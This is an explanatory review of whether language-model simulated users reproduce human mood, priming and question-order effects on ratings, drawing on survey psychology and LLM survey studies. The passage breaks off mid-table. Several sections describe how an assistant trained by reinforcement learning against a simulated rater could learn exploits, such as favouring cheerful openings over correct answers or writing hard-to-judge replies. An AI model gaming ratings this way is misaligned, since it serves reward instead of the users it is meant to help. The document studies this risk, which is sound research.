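# Do language-model simulated users reproduce human mood and context effects on ratings?

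## Simulated users as raters

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. A late stage of their training usually relies on ratings. A rater scores the assistant's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rater can be a person, but increasingly it is another language model playing a person. Such a simulated user writes the human side of a conversation, rates the assistant, or does both.

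People rate the same answer differently depending on their mood, what they have just read and which question came first. An assistant trained on their ratings could in principle learn to exploit these effects instead of helping. Whether an assistant could also learn this from simulated ratings, and whether it would then work on people, depends on how much mood and context change simulated ratings compared with human ones.

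### Building a simulated user

Researchers usually create a simulated user by writing a prompt for a general-purpose language model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt in full. The prompt tells the model to act as a human with a task to finish, and gives it a goal, the conversation so far and a persona. The goal might be getting a website into PDF format, which another model has summarised from a real logged conversation. The persona consists of guidelines to put in little effort, hold details back at first, make the occasional mistake and mention preferences. The model returns a summary of what the assistant has offered, private reasoning about what to say next, and either its next message or, once the goal looks met, a stop signal.

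*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator as drawing the next message u from a probability distribution P(u | C, Ψ), where C is the conversation so far and Ψ is whatever the developer supplies about the person, from nothing to a full personal chat history. Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on the human side of real conversations so that it imitates how people type to an assistant. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models.

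Suh and colleagues separate rating from writing. Two other language models act as judges, with their own instructions. Each judge sees the user's goal and the whole conversation and gives a helpfulness score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to write the user's messages and to rate the user's satisfaction. The short basic prompt includes the goal, the conversation so far, and a note that users make typos and tend to be lazy. The model then writes the next message and gives a satisfaction rating from 1 ("Bad") to 5 ("Perfect"). The prompt doesn't mention how the user feels, and the points on the scale describe how well the assistant did the task. Any mood effect in such ratings must therefore come from how the model interprets the conversation or from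 habits it acquired in training.

Other designs divide the simulated user's work more finely. *EmoHarbor* (2026) splits it among a "thinker" that updates an inner state, a "talker" that puts that state into words, and an "evaluator" that reads the full record of inner states and rates the conversation. At every turn, the simulator in *UXBench Pro* (2026) produces the next query, four scores from 1 to 5 (one for emotional fit), and a decision to continue or leave.

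Naous and colleagues also trained simulators to give ratings. The training messages came from real WildChat users, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the 238,636 ratings by inferring what each user thought from the user's next message and the quality of the assistant's answer. Its instructions limited these inferred thoughts to things a person could check at a glance, such as format or length. A user's bad mood from causes outside the chat would show up in this data only if it affected what the user typed.

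The researchers then compared the simulators with people on 909 conversations whose human participants had rated the assistant themselves. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators and 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes, where 1 means the two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. At the largest size, the difference could be due to chance. These correlations are useful evidence about ordering, but a simulator could order conversations well and still react three times too strongly to a cheerful greeting, or not react at all.

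### From scores to a changed policy

An assistant's policy is its learned way of responding, and reinforcement learning is the procedure that uses scores to change it. Suh and colleagues use a version called GRPO, in which the assistant holds five separate conversations with the simulated user from the same starting point and the judges score each one. The algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the assistant's model so that replies in the better-scoring conversations become slightly more probable and those in the worse-scoring ones slightly less. It repeats this from other starting points for about 300 rounds of 320 conversations. The simulator usually stays frozen, as in *MIMESIS* (2026), where training updates only the assistant, to raise its expected reward. The procedure does not distinguish scores earned by helping from scores earned in other ways. Behaviour that raises the rating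 without giving the help is an exploit, and an exploit transfers if it also raises the ratings of real people. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant trained against a single simulator may learn to exploit that simulator's quirks.

Developers accept that risk because using real people is expensive. One run with simulated users takes about three days on eight graphics processors and covers roughly 100,000 conversations, while the same team's study with real people had 283 participants. Simulation also avoids exposing the public to a half-trained assistant, and it allows training on long conversations. A logged conversation cannot show how the user would have answered a different reply, but a simulated user responds to whatever the assistant writes, so training can credit a clarifying question that leads to a better answer two turns later. Naous and colleagues estimate that using one model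 as both simulated user and judge cut the computation for a training run from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ operations to 2.45 × 10¹⁹, and the resulting assistant did about as well on their benchmark as one trained with a separate judge.

### Mood, priming and order

A mood effect is a change in a rating caused by the rater's passing feelings rather than by the thing rated. For example, a diner who has just had good news rates a meal higher than they would have the day before. The classic demonstration is *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983). They asked 61 undergraduates to describe a recent happy or sad event, and those who described a happy one reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole.

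Priming is a change in a judgment caused by something brought to mind shortly before. Someone who reads about a burglary may rate their own street as less safe, even if their mood hasn't changed. Priming and mood effects are hard to separate even in people, since recalling a sad event brings on sad thoughts as well as a sad mood. Schwarz and Clore partly avoided this problem in a second experiment by interviewing people on sunny or rainy days. This approach isn't possible with a simulated user that takes in only text, because any text meant to put it in a mood could also prime it.

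An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence of questions or answer options. For example, a hotel guest may rate the whole stay lower if the feedback form first asks about the noisy lift. For answer options, Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that people tend to pick items late in the list when they hear it by telephone and items near the top when they fill in the form themselves.

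A rating can move towards what came before it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Assimilation raises the rating of an average dessert after a superb main course, while contrast lowers the rating of a decent film after a masterpiece.

Order effects could arise at many points in a simulated user's output, because a language model generates text in sequence and each part becomes context for the next. For example, the trained simulators of Naous and colleagues generate the five parts of an evaluation one after another, including a thought, a yes/no/partially verdict on whether the assistant followed instructions, and the rating.

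### Level error and effect error

Suppose people rate a plain reply 7.0 out of 10 on average, and the same reply 7.2 when it has a cheerful opening. Suppose also that a simulated user rates the two versions 7.9 and 8.5.

Even without any cheerfulness, the simulated user's rating is too high by 7.9 − 7.0 = 0.9 points, a constant gap called the level error. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that one likely source is that developers train assistants to be positive and accommodating, and these traits persist when the same model plays someone else.

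The simulated user also reacts too strongly. The opening shifts people's ratings by 0.2 and the simulated user's by 0.6, so the effect ratio, the simulated shift divided by the human shift, is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Someone who compared only the cheerful replies would find a gap of 1.3 points and could not tell how much of it was general leniency. Subtracting 0.9 from every simulated rating corrects the leniency, but the ratings become 7.0 and 7.6, so the effect ratio is still 3.

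The effect error is more worrying for training than the constant offset, because GRPO compares conversations within a group. Adding 0.9 to every score doesn't change those comparisons, but exaggerating the effect of cheerfulness does. If a correct answer adds 0.4 points for both people and the simulated user, people value correctness twice as much as a cheerful opening (0.4 against 0.2), while the simulated user values it less (0.4 against 0.6). When the two compete, the policy therefore learns to favor the cheerful opening over the correct answer.

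The errors are not fully independent. A simulated user that already rates the plain reply 9.7 out of 10 can raise its rating by only 0.3 points, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.5, however sensitive the simulated user is.

Simulated answers often vary less than human answers to the same question, which is called dispersion compression. Anthis and colleagues cite a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices ranged widely around a median of 17. Compression can inflate the standardized effect, d, which psychologists often report. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, the human shift above is d = 0.1. If simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the simulated shift is d = 1.0. The simulated shift is then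 ten times the human shift when measured by d, but three times when measured in raw points. The standardized effect is useful when studies used different scales, but rewards come in points, so the ratio of raw shifts better indicates what a policy would learn.

A comparison between simulated and human ratings can come out in six ways.

| Outcome | Human shift | Simulated shift | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
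| No effect | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Too small | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Matched | +0.2 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Too large | +0.2 | +0.6 | 3 |
| Reversed | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| An effect people do not have | 0 | +0.2 | undefined |

The experiments in the following sections fall among these six, some only roughly. A study with no human comparison can show that simulated ratings move, but not whether they move by the right amount. When the human shift is close to zero, small measurement errors can greatly change the ratio of simulated to human shift, so a reported ratio of 10 may mean very little.

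### Three meanings of simulated mood

Researchers mean at least three different things by a simulated user's mood or emotion, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

Some simulated users are given a mood in the prompt. One persona in the experiments of Suh and colleagues reads "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers", and the model plays it by complaining that replies are too long. Strictly, this is a disposition rather than a passing feeling. It tests how a model portrays an impatient person, which may or may not resemble how impatience changes a real person's ratings. The judges see the goal and the conversation but not the persona, so the persona affects scores only indirectly. The researchers still expected difficult personas to draw lower scores for equally good replies, so they gave all the conversations in a group the same one. With this sensible precaution,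 the policy gains nothing from a mood the user arrives with, but it could still exploit a mood that its own replies bring about, because that mood differs between conversations.

Sometimes the emotion is in the text the model is rating. For example, a researcher might add "devastated" to a story and compare the model's scores before and after. The score may change, but that may be the right response to a different story. The cheerful opening in the worked example is also part of the rated text. It may lift a person's mood, but for a simulated user it is a few more words of input. The effect ratio compares the sizes of the shifts in human and simulated ratings, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause.

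Some simulated users have a mood that is updated throughout the conversation. The prompt in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) has the model rewrite a description of the user's internal state after every exchange. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulated user a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, the simulated user reasons about how the reply would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, which shapes its next message. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the conversation.

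The simulated user's feeling looks like the closest thing to a human mood, but it does not by itself test for a mood effect. The assistant's replies caused the feeling, and the rating is that feeling, so there is no passing mood from another source to distort the rating. A test would need the simulated user to get bad news unrelated to the assistant and then rate the same reply.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a mood set in advance with one that builds up during the conversation. Each scenario sets starting, success and failure levels for negative emotion and trust, and the simulator updates the current levels after every reply. The final score measures progress from the start. If anger starts at 80, the success level is 30 and the conversation ends at 55, the anger part of the score is (55 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.5, so the assistant isn't penalized just because the user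 arrived angry. During training, the reward for each turn is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in trust, divided by 100. A reply that lowers anger by 10 and raises trust by 6 therefore earns 0.08. The formula has no separate term for whether the user's problem was solved.

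## How mood, priming and question order move human ratings

Calculating an effect ratio requires knowing how far human ratings shift. Most of the human evidence on mood, priming and question order comes from asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. These experiments indicate how easily passing influences move human ratings in general, but they are only a rough guide to how far a cheerful greeting would move the rating of a chatbot, because rating a life is a different task from rating an assistant's reply. The early experiments were small and reported huge effects that became famous. Later experiments were much larger and mostly found small effects, but their results are less well known.

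### How people build an answer

Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people form a satisfaction score when someone asks for it. Few people have one already stored in memory. Psychologists call this account the judgment model.

When people judge how their life is going, the easiest evidence to use is how they feel at that moment. If the feeling is strong and seems informative, they answer from it. If it is faint or clearly comes from something irrelevant, they recall a few facts about their life, stopping once they have enough for an answer, and compare the resulting picture with a standard such as their own past, their expectations or other people's lives. They may also make the answer sound better before giving it. People report higher well-being to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone.

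The facts that come to mind depend on a person's lasting concerns and on what they were just thinking about. Someone going through a divorce will think of their marriage whatever the questionnaire asks, while someone with an ordinary marriage may think of it only because the previous question mentioned it. The model therefore predicts that a question changes later answers most when it brings up something relevant that the person would not otherwise have considered.

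The same memory can push an answer up or down. It raises or lowers the rating directly if the person counts it as part of their present life, but has the opposite effect if they use it as a standard of comparison. Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger showed this in 1985 by having people write about good or bad events and then rate their happiness and satisfaction. Schwarz and Strack (1988), in *Evaluating one's life*, give the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 11:

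| What people wrote about | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Events from years ago | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Past event, in a few words | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Past event, in one or two vivid pages | 9.1 | 7.9 |

Recalling recent good events raised ratings (assimilation), while recalling good events from years ago lowered them (contrast), presumably because the present seemed dull in comparison. When people wrote a page or two about the events in vivid detail, their mood also changed, and this affected their ratings more than the contrast did.

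The model also predicts that mood affects broad judgments more than narrow ones, because a whole life is hard to judge by comparison. The results of the German football team's 1982 championship matches changed people's satisfaction with life but not with their work or income. In another experiment, students sat either in a friendly office or in a small, dirty, overheated, foul-smelling laboratory. The laboratory lowered their satisfaction with life but raised their satisfaction with their own housing from 7.4 to 8.6, perhaps because their rooms looked better by comparison. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on mood and judgment, describes a similar contrast effect in an experiment where people rated funny film clips higher after a film that put them in a bad mood than after one that put them in a good mood.

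Rating one reply from an assistant is a narrow judgment with fairly clear criteria. If the model is right, mood should affect these ratings less than it affects ratings of life satisfaction, and could shift them in the opposite direction.

### The famous experiments

In the telephone experiment that Schwarz and Clore published in 1983, a research assistant called 84 University of Illinois students, either on the first sunny days after a long gray spell or during a stretch of rain. She did not mention the weather, asked about it in passing, or described it as a subject of the study. The two weather conditions and three openings made six groups of about 14 students.

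When the caller didn't mention the weather, students rated their satisfaction with life at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, a gap of 1.71 points. Schwarz and Strack's 1988 chapter averages the satisfaction and happiness ratings, which gives a gap of 2.1 points. That gap shrank to 0.2 when the caller drew attention to the weather.

Schwarz and Clore cared most about the finding that a remark about the weather removed rain's effect on ratings. Rain might lower ratings because a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, or because people treat the mood itself as evidence about their lives. The remark gives people a reason to discount the mood as evidence, but it doesn't take away the bad memories. It also didn't change the mood that students reported at the end of the call, so they concluded that people use mood as information.

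The best-known order effect comes from Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*. They asked students how often they went on dates and how happy they were with life in general, with about 60 students for each version of the questionnaire. When the life question came first, the correlation between the answers was −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. It fell to 0.15 when an introduction presented both questions as being about areas of life that matter for well-being. The researchers attribute the fall to a conversational norm against repeating oneself, which leads people who have just discussed dating to take the life question to be about everything else.

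Sources differ on the first of these correlations. Econlib quotes an article by Kahneman and colleagues that gives it as −0.012, but the table in Schwarz and Strack's chapter has −0.12. The numbers are also easy to confuse with those from a closely related experiment. In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) asked 180 students how happy they were with their dating, instead of how often they dated. The correlation was 0.16 with the life question first, 0.55 with the dating question first and 0.26 with a joint introduction.

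In that experiment, question order changed the correlation but had no significant effect on average happiness. Presumably, thinking about dating raised some students' ratings and lowered others' by roughly offsetting amounts. An effect ratio based on average ratings would not show this, so a test of simulated users also has to compare correlations.

Question order can also change average ratings. In a 1979 American survey by Schuman and Presser, 52.4% of married people described their life as "very happy" when that question came first, but only 38.1% did after a question about their marriage. Most of them had described their marriage as very happy, so they may have set it aside and judged the rest of their life. In another survey, general happiness was higher after a question about marriage than after one about money. Whether a happy marriage raises or lowers the next answer seems to depend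 on whether people think the two questions belong together.

Question-order effects can weaken when a survey also asks about other topics. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) found that satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life had a correlation of 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. When questions about work and leisure also came before the life question, the correlation was only 0.46.

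### What larger samples found

Yap and colleagues collected all the experiments they could find on mood and life satisfaction. The experiments averaged 11 people per group, and their effects typically ranged from d = 1 to d = 2.5. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, points out that these effects are at least as large as the usual effects of such procedures on mood itself. This is implausible because, if a sad film lowers life satisfaction only by lowering mood, it should change satisfaction less than it changes mood.

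Small samples can produce such numbers without any misconduct. With 11 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if d is at least 2.09 × √(2/11) = 0.89. If the true effect is 0.15, any significant result in the right direction exaggerates it at least about sixfold. Journals at the time rarely published nonsignificant results. An experiment would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15.

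Yap and colleagues then ran nine new experiments with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction. The combined estimate was about d = 0.15, less than a tenth of the original average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in the weather experiment, this is about a quarter of a point. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also found that many classic psychology effects are smaller or absent in bigger samples.

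Mood appears to matter even less for more factual questions. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) describes experiments that put most participants in a good or bad mood but barely changed their reports of their working conditions, health and personality. Answers to a few items, including job satisfaction, may have shifted, but with so many statistical tests, some would appear to shift by chance.

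The weather effect has replicated less well. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared almost a million Americans' life satisfaction with the weather where they lived and found no systematic effect, even on unseasonable days. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden made the same comparison with about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey. They reported a detectable effect, about as large as that of acquiring a mild disability, but Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015) describes it as basically zero. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad's *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* also found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, larger for women and people in poor health. Weather may therefore have some influence, but far less than 1.7 points. For comparison, Simonsohn notes that people who married in the past year differ from people who were widowed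 by about 1.5 points on the same scale.

Differences in design do not seem to explain the gap between the original result and the surveys. Schwarz and Clore chose days when the weather should have affected mood strongly, whereas the surveys cover the whole year. But Simonsohn observes that the original result came mainly from the rainy days, which fell several days into a rainy period and so were much like ordinary rainy days. Survey respondents also answer many other questions first and might attribute their mood to one of those, but the students had likewise been making judgments all day before the phone rang. The Australian answers had a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with about 1.69 for the students, so they were not too noisy to reveal an effect.

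Schwarz objects more convincingly that the 1983 experiment was about how people interpret their mood, while the large surveys didn't measure mood at all. If ordinary weather barely changes how people feel, the theory of mood as information predicts that it will barely change their life satisfaction either. Simonsohn agrees that the failed weather studies do not refute the theory. The nine experiments by Yap and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they tested mood itself, and they suggest that mood has at most a small effect on life-satisfaction ratings.

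The large changes in correlation reported for question order also failed to replicate in Schimmack and Oishi (2005), whose meta-analysis found that most studies of item order show only small differences. They argue that this is to be expected because people already have their health and relationships in mind when they judge their lives, so a question about either adds little. A question about the local buses does bring up something new, but most people consider buses irrelevant to how satisfied they are with life.

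Researchers also disagree about why people's answers vary. Schwarz and Strack cite a finding that answers to the same question, asked twice within an hour, correlate at no more than 0.60. Schimmack replies on his blog, Replication Index, that random error alone gives single questions a reliability of about 0.6. Lucas, Freedman and Cornman tested this more directly and found a correlation of 0.62 over an hour-long interview. However, the questions in between had no major effect on the second answer, and both answers agreed equally well with the same people's answers from earlier years. A realistic simulated user's ratings should therefore vary somewhat when it is asked again, but mostly at random.

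### Politics before the ladder

One large order effect has held up. In January 2008 the polling company Gallup began telephoning 1,000 American adults a day and asking them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Because 2008 was an election year, the interviewers asked political questions immediately before the ladder question, about voting plans, approval of the president and whether the country was heading in the right direction.

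Average ladder ratings then jumped when Gallup changed the political questions it asked beforehand. From January 6, 2009, Gallup asked only a random half of its respondents the political questions, while the other half started with the ladder. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) compared the two halves over the next three months, with roughly 45,000 people in each. Asking the political questions first lowered the average rating by about 0.6 of a rung.

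That is about as much as the average fell during 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by the same amount. But if ladder ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, the effect is only d = 0.3, which is twice the mood effect Yap and colleagues found but far smaller than the effects in the early experiments.

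The influence was still measurable about 16 questions later, when people who had answered the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were also 1.7 points more likely to report a lot of stress the day before, but no less likely to report happiness, smiling or enjoyment.

The effect was also easy to remove. In April 2009 Gallup added a question after the political ones: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The gap fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. It disappeared in August, when Gallup cut the political questions to one, about approval of President Obama. The *World Happiness Report 2013* warns that a transition question like this can have its own context effect, for example by making people think mainly about family and relationships.

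*Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that being asked about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also shifted ratings in favor of older people and raised African Americans' ratings. The effect therefore depends on what people think when they hear the question. A simulated user with the average American's political views could reproduce the 0.6-rung effect and still be wrong about most individuals.

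Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 4,500 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the political question again affected ratings. The researchers tried three remedies that inserted other questions or added text to redirect attention. Only one reduced the effect, so Gallup's fix may not work in every questionnaire.

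Researchers have not settled how the political questions affect ratings. They might put people in a worse mood, bring the country's problems to mind, or both. For a survey average, the mechanism matters less than the fact that everyone receives the questions in the same order. Schwarz and Strack note that passing moods differ from person to person and mostly cancel out, whereas question order biases the whole sample. Likewise, a badly ordered feedback form could bias every rating an assistant receives, even if users' moods average out.

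### What a faithful simulated user should reproduce

The large-sample results suggest the following targets.

| What comes before the rating | Early result | Large-sample result | What a faithful simulated user should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions, then the life ladder | – | −0.6 rung | A clear drop, concentrated among people unhappy with the country's direction |
| The same, with a question about personal life in between | – | Less than 0.1 rung | Little or no drop |
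| A good or bad mood, then life satisfaction | d = 1 to 2.5 | d ≈ 0.15 | A weak shift |
| A question about one part of life, then life as a whole | Correlation rises from −0.12 to 0.66 | Small changes in correlation | A weak change in correlation |
| Sun or rain, then life satisfaction | 1.7 points | Close to zero | No noticeable shift |
| A good or bad mood, then reports on work, health or personality | – | Little or no change | No noticeable shift |

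A simulated user might match the early results instead, because language models learn from text and a lot of text repeats the famous findings. By 2015 Schwarz and Clore's article was among the 20 most cited in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and a paper about the story behind it had more than 450 citations. The dating experiment appears in popular writing about happiness, sometimes with the wrong number. If the replications appear less often in the training text, a model could learn that rain makes people much less satisfied with their lives, even though data from a million Americans show no such effect.

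This is a hypothesis, but it affects how to interpret any test of simulated users. A bad mood lowers people's life satisfaction ratings by only about a quarter of a point. If it lowered a simulated user's rating by 1.7 points, the effect ratio would be about 7, even though the result would look like a successful reproduction of the classic research. Comparing famous manipulations with obscure ones that have similar effects on people could help test the hypothesis. If the simulated user reacts much more strongly to the famous ones, it has probably learned the published findings rather than the behavior.

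In the 1983 weather experiment, the weather's effect on ratings almost disappeared when the caller mentioned the weather. A text-only simulated user can be told that it is raining only by mentioning the rain. A line in a prompt is not quite the same as a caller's casual question, but neither the experiment nor the later surveys give much reason to expect a large difference between sunny and rainy prompts. If a large difference appears anyway, the model is probably repeating the famous result without accounting for how mentioning the weather changed it.

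## Survey questions reworded and reordered for language models

Survey researchers have known for decades which small changes to a question affect people's answers and which don't. Surveys are therefore a convenient place to start testing simulated users, because much of the human data needed for comparison already exists. These experiments address the more basic issue of whether a language model answering in a person's place reacts to the same features of a question as people do. The questions are about politics, trust and daily habits. None of the experiments includes ratings of an assistant or an attempt to put the simulated respondent in a good or bad mood.

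### Human biases and harmless typos

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests in 2023, published in 2024. They assembled 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each with an original and an altered version, gave them to nine language models, and drew 50 answers to each question.

Many of the alterations are known to change people's answers. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and they are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Reversing the order of the answer options changes which ones they pick. If a middle option is added, some people choose it, and if "don't know" is removed, undecided people move towards the middle of the scale. Three other kinds of alteration, such as typos, do not change people's answers.

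For example, if a model picks "a great deal" in 30 of 50 answers when that option is listed first and in 20 of 50 when it is listed last, the measured shift is 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points toward the earlier position. Two sets of 50 answers from a model with no strong preference can easily differ by 10 points by chance, so a single question proves little. Averaging the shifts across all questions that test the same bias gives a steadier number, whose sign can be compared with that of the human shift.

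No model matched people on all five biases, and all of them reacted to changes that people ignore. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than other models to the changes that produce the five biases in people, and more to the typos. Developers usually build simulated users from models trained on human feedback, so a simulated user may miss some human effects and show others that people don't have.

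The finding about typos in survey questions suggests that a model's answers depend on surface features of the text it reads. When a model rates an assistant's reply, that text includes both the rating question and the reply. The question stays the same throughout training, so its wording alone can't favor one reply over another, but training can change the reply.

### The last option on the list

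In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) repeated the exercise with 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, trust, religion and politics. They altered each question in ten ways and asked each of nine newer models every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

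Reversing the answer options, which moved "very important" from first place to last, made all nine models choose it more often. The relative increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with the largest for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. An increase of 2,027% could mean a rise from 2% of answers to 43%. Kang's *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) reports that a later version of the study covered 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and that almost all of the models favored the last option.

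The models received the options as text, but their answers were more like those of people who hear the options over the telephone. Rupprecht and colleagues did not have a human group answer the same questions in both orders, so their results don't give an effect ratio.

The preference for the last option isn't universal either. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* reports tests of 43 models on the American Community Survey, a large U.S. Census Bureau questionnaire. The models' answers also depended heavily on position and labels, but one bias was towards whichever answer was labeled "A", normally the first option. Rupprecht and colleagues labeled their options with numbers, which may explain part of the difference.

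*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for the size of the effect on a scale. The team asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as conservatives, Germans or women, and flipped the answer scale for a random half of its answers. Converted to a range from 0 to 1, the answers averaged about 0.47 with the original scale and 0.26 with the flipped one. That shift of about 0.2 would be 0.8 points on a rating scale from 1 to 5. It hardly varied with the group the model was playing, which suggests that it came from the underlying model. The team describes the corresponding effects in humans as generally modest and suspects that the model's small size is one reason its shift was larger.

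They kept half the answers from each version of the scale and averaged them. This corrects the average, although each answer still has the bias of the list it came from.

In training, a bias that shifts every rating equally is only a level error and does little damage. It can do more if the shift depends on the reply. For example, if a simulated user picks the last option whenever it can't tell how good a reply is, and that option is "Perfect", the assistant could raise its reward by writing replies that are hard to judge. None of these experiments tests for that.

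When Rupprecht and colleagues gave models a long scale of eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle option significantly more often than any other. A simulated user that scores helpfulness from 0 to 10 might do the same, although a question about values gives it less information to base an answer on than a conversation does.

### How steady are larger models?

Rupprecht and colleagues also misspelled words, substituted synonyms and paraphrased whole questions. They counted a model as fully robust on a question if its 25 answers had an identical distribution before and after the change. The two largest models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, were often fully robust on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B was fully robust on fewer than 5% on average. For most models, paraphrasing reduced robustness more than substituting synonyms did, and combining a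 paraphrase with reversed options reduced it the most.

Larger models may well be less sensitive to wording, but this measure also favors any model that always gives the same answer. If a model were equally likely to give either of two answers, two runs of 25 with the same question would produce identical counts only about 11% of the time. The smaller models' answers to the same question varied more, so part of the gap is due to chance.

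Other researchers found similar instability with the same survey. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), answers to 56.3% of the questions varied across eight versions of the prompt, though at least six of the eight versions produced the same answer on 68.1% of the questions.

One of the ten alterations comes closer to priming or a mood effect. Rupprecht and colleagues added "This is very important to my research!" after the answer options, with a warning not to refuse. Some of the larger models refused slightly less often and others didn't change, while two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, refused more. The added text is both an emotional cue and an appeal for cooperation, and the researchers analyzed refusals, so the result helps little in predicting whether emotional pressure would make ratings more generous.

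### Shuffling a whole questionnaire

The experiments above presented each question separately. Simulated users often make several judgments in a row, so the order of those judgments could matter too.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested how much question order matters. Their panel consists of invented South Koreans, each with an age, an occupation, a region and a short life story. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash played each persona and answered a 36-item questionnaire about media and technology in a single pass. For 1,141 of the personas, they compared three passes in the standard order with one in which each persona got the questions in its own random order.

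Five of the eight usage figures changed significantly. The real survey's figures are in the last column.

| Share using the service | Standard order | Random order | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | 22.9% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 13.8% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Metaverse | 1.6% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

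The largest difference between any two passes in the standard order was 2.8 points, so the first four changes are clearly larger than the model's usual variation. On the short-form question, the answer changed for 32% of personas when the order changed, compared with 14% between two passes in the standard order.

In the standard order, the short-form question came right after questions about streaming services and YouTube, which Kim and Cho suspect partly explains the low figure. The model may have treated short-form video as separate from the services it had just reported using. Married people may have done something similar in the 1979 survey. But the random orders mix hundreds of sequences, so the experiment can't show which earlier question was responsible.

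It also has no human comparison. Real respondents answered the questions in one order, as part of a much longer interview, and might have reported different habits in another order. Random order moved the simulated figure for short-form video closer to the survey result and moved the figures for subscriptions and generative AI further from it. The average error fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but this doesn't show that the model reacts to order as people do.

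The personas rated some statements on five-point scales, and the average scores rose by 0.05 to 0.30 points when yes/no questions appeared among these statements. Moving questions around was enough to produce a shift of 0.30, which is larger than many effects a cheerful greeting might plausibly have on people.

Models differ in how much they depend on earlier answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models personality tests, presenting each question either on its own or after all the earlier questions and answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were sensitive to question order and relied heavily on the earlier conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were robust to question order, but the earlier conversation still changed the personality they reported.

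Keeping the earlier conversation in the prompt also made most models more consistent. When Sandhan and colleagues rearranged the answer options across three runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same score all three times on 12% of the questions without its earlier answers and on 59% with them. They think that models treat their earlier answers as examples to follow. A simulated user might therefore look more stable because it is repeating itself, and this repetition could also affect the results of a question-order experiment.

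### Clinton, Gore and the QQ equality

In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. Kang gives the share who answered yes:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
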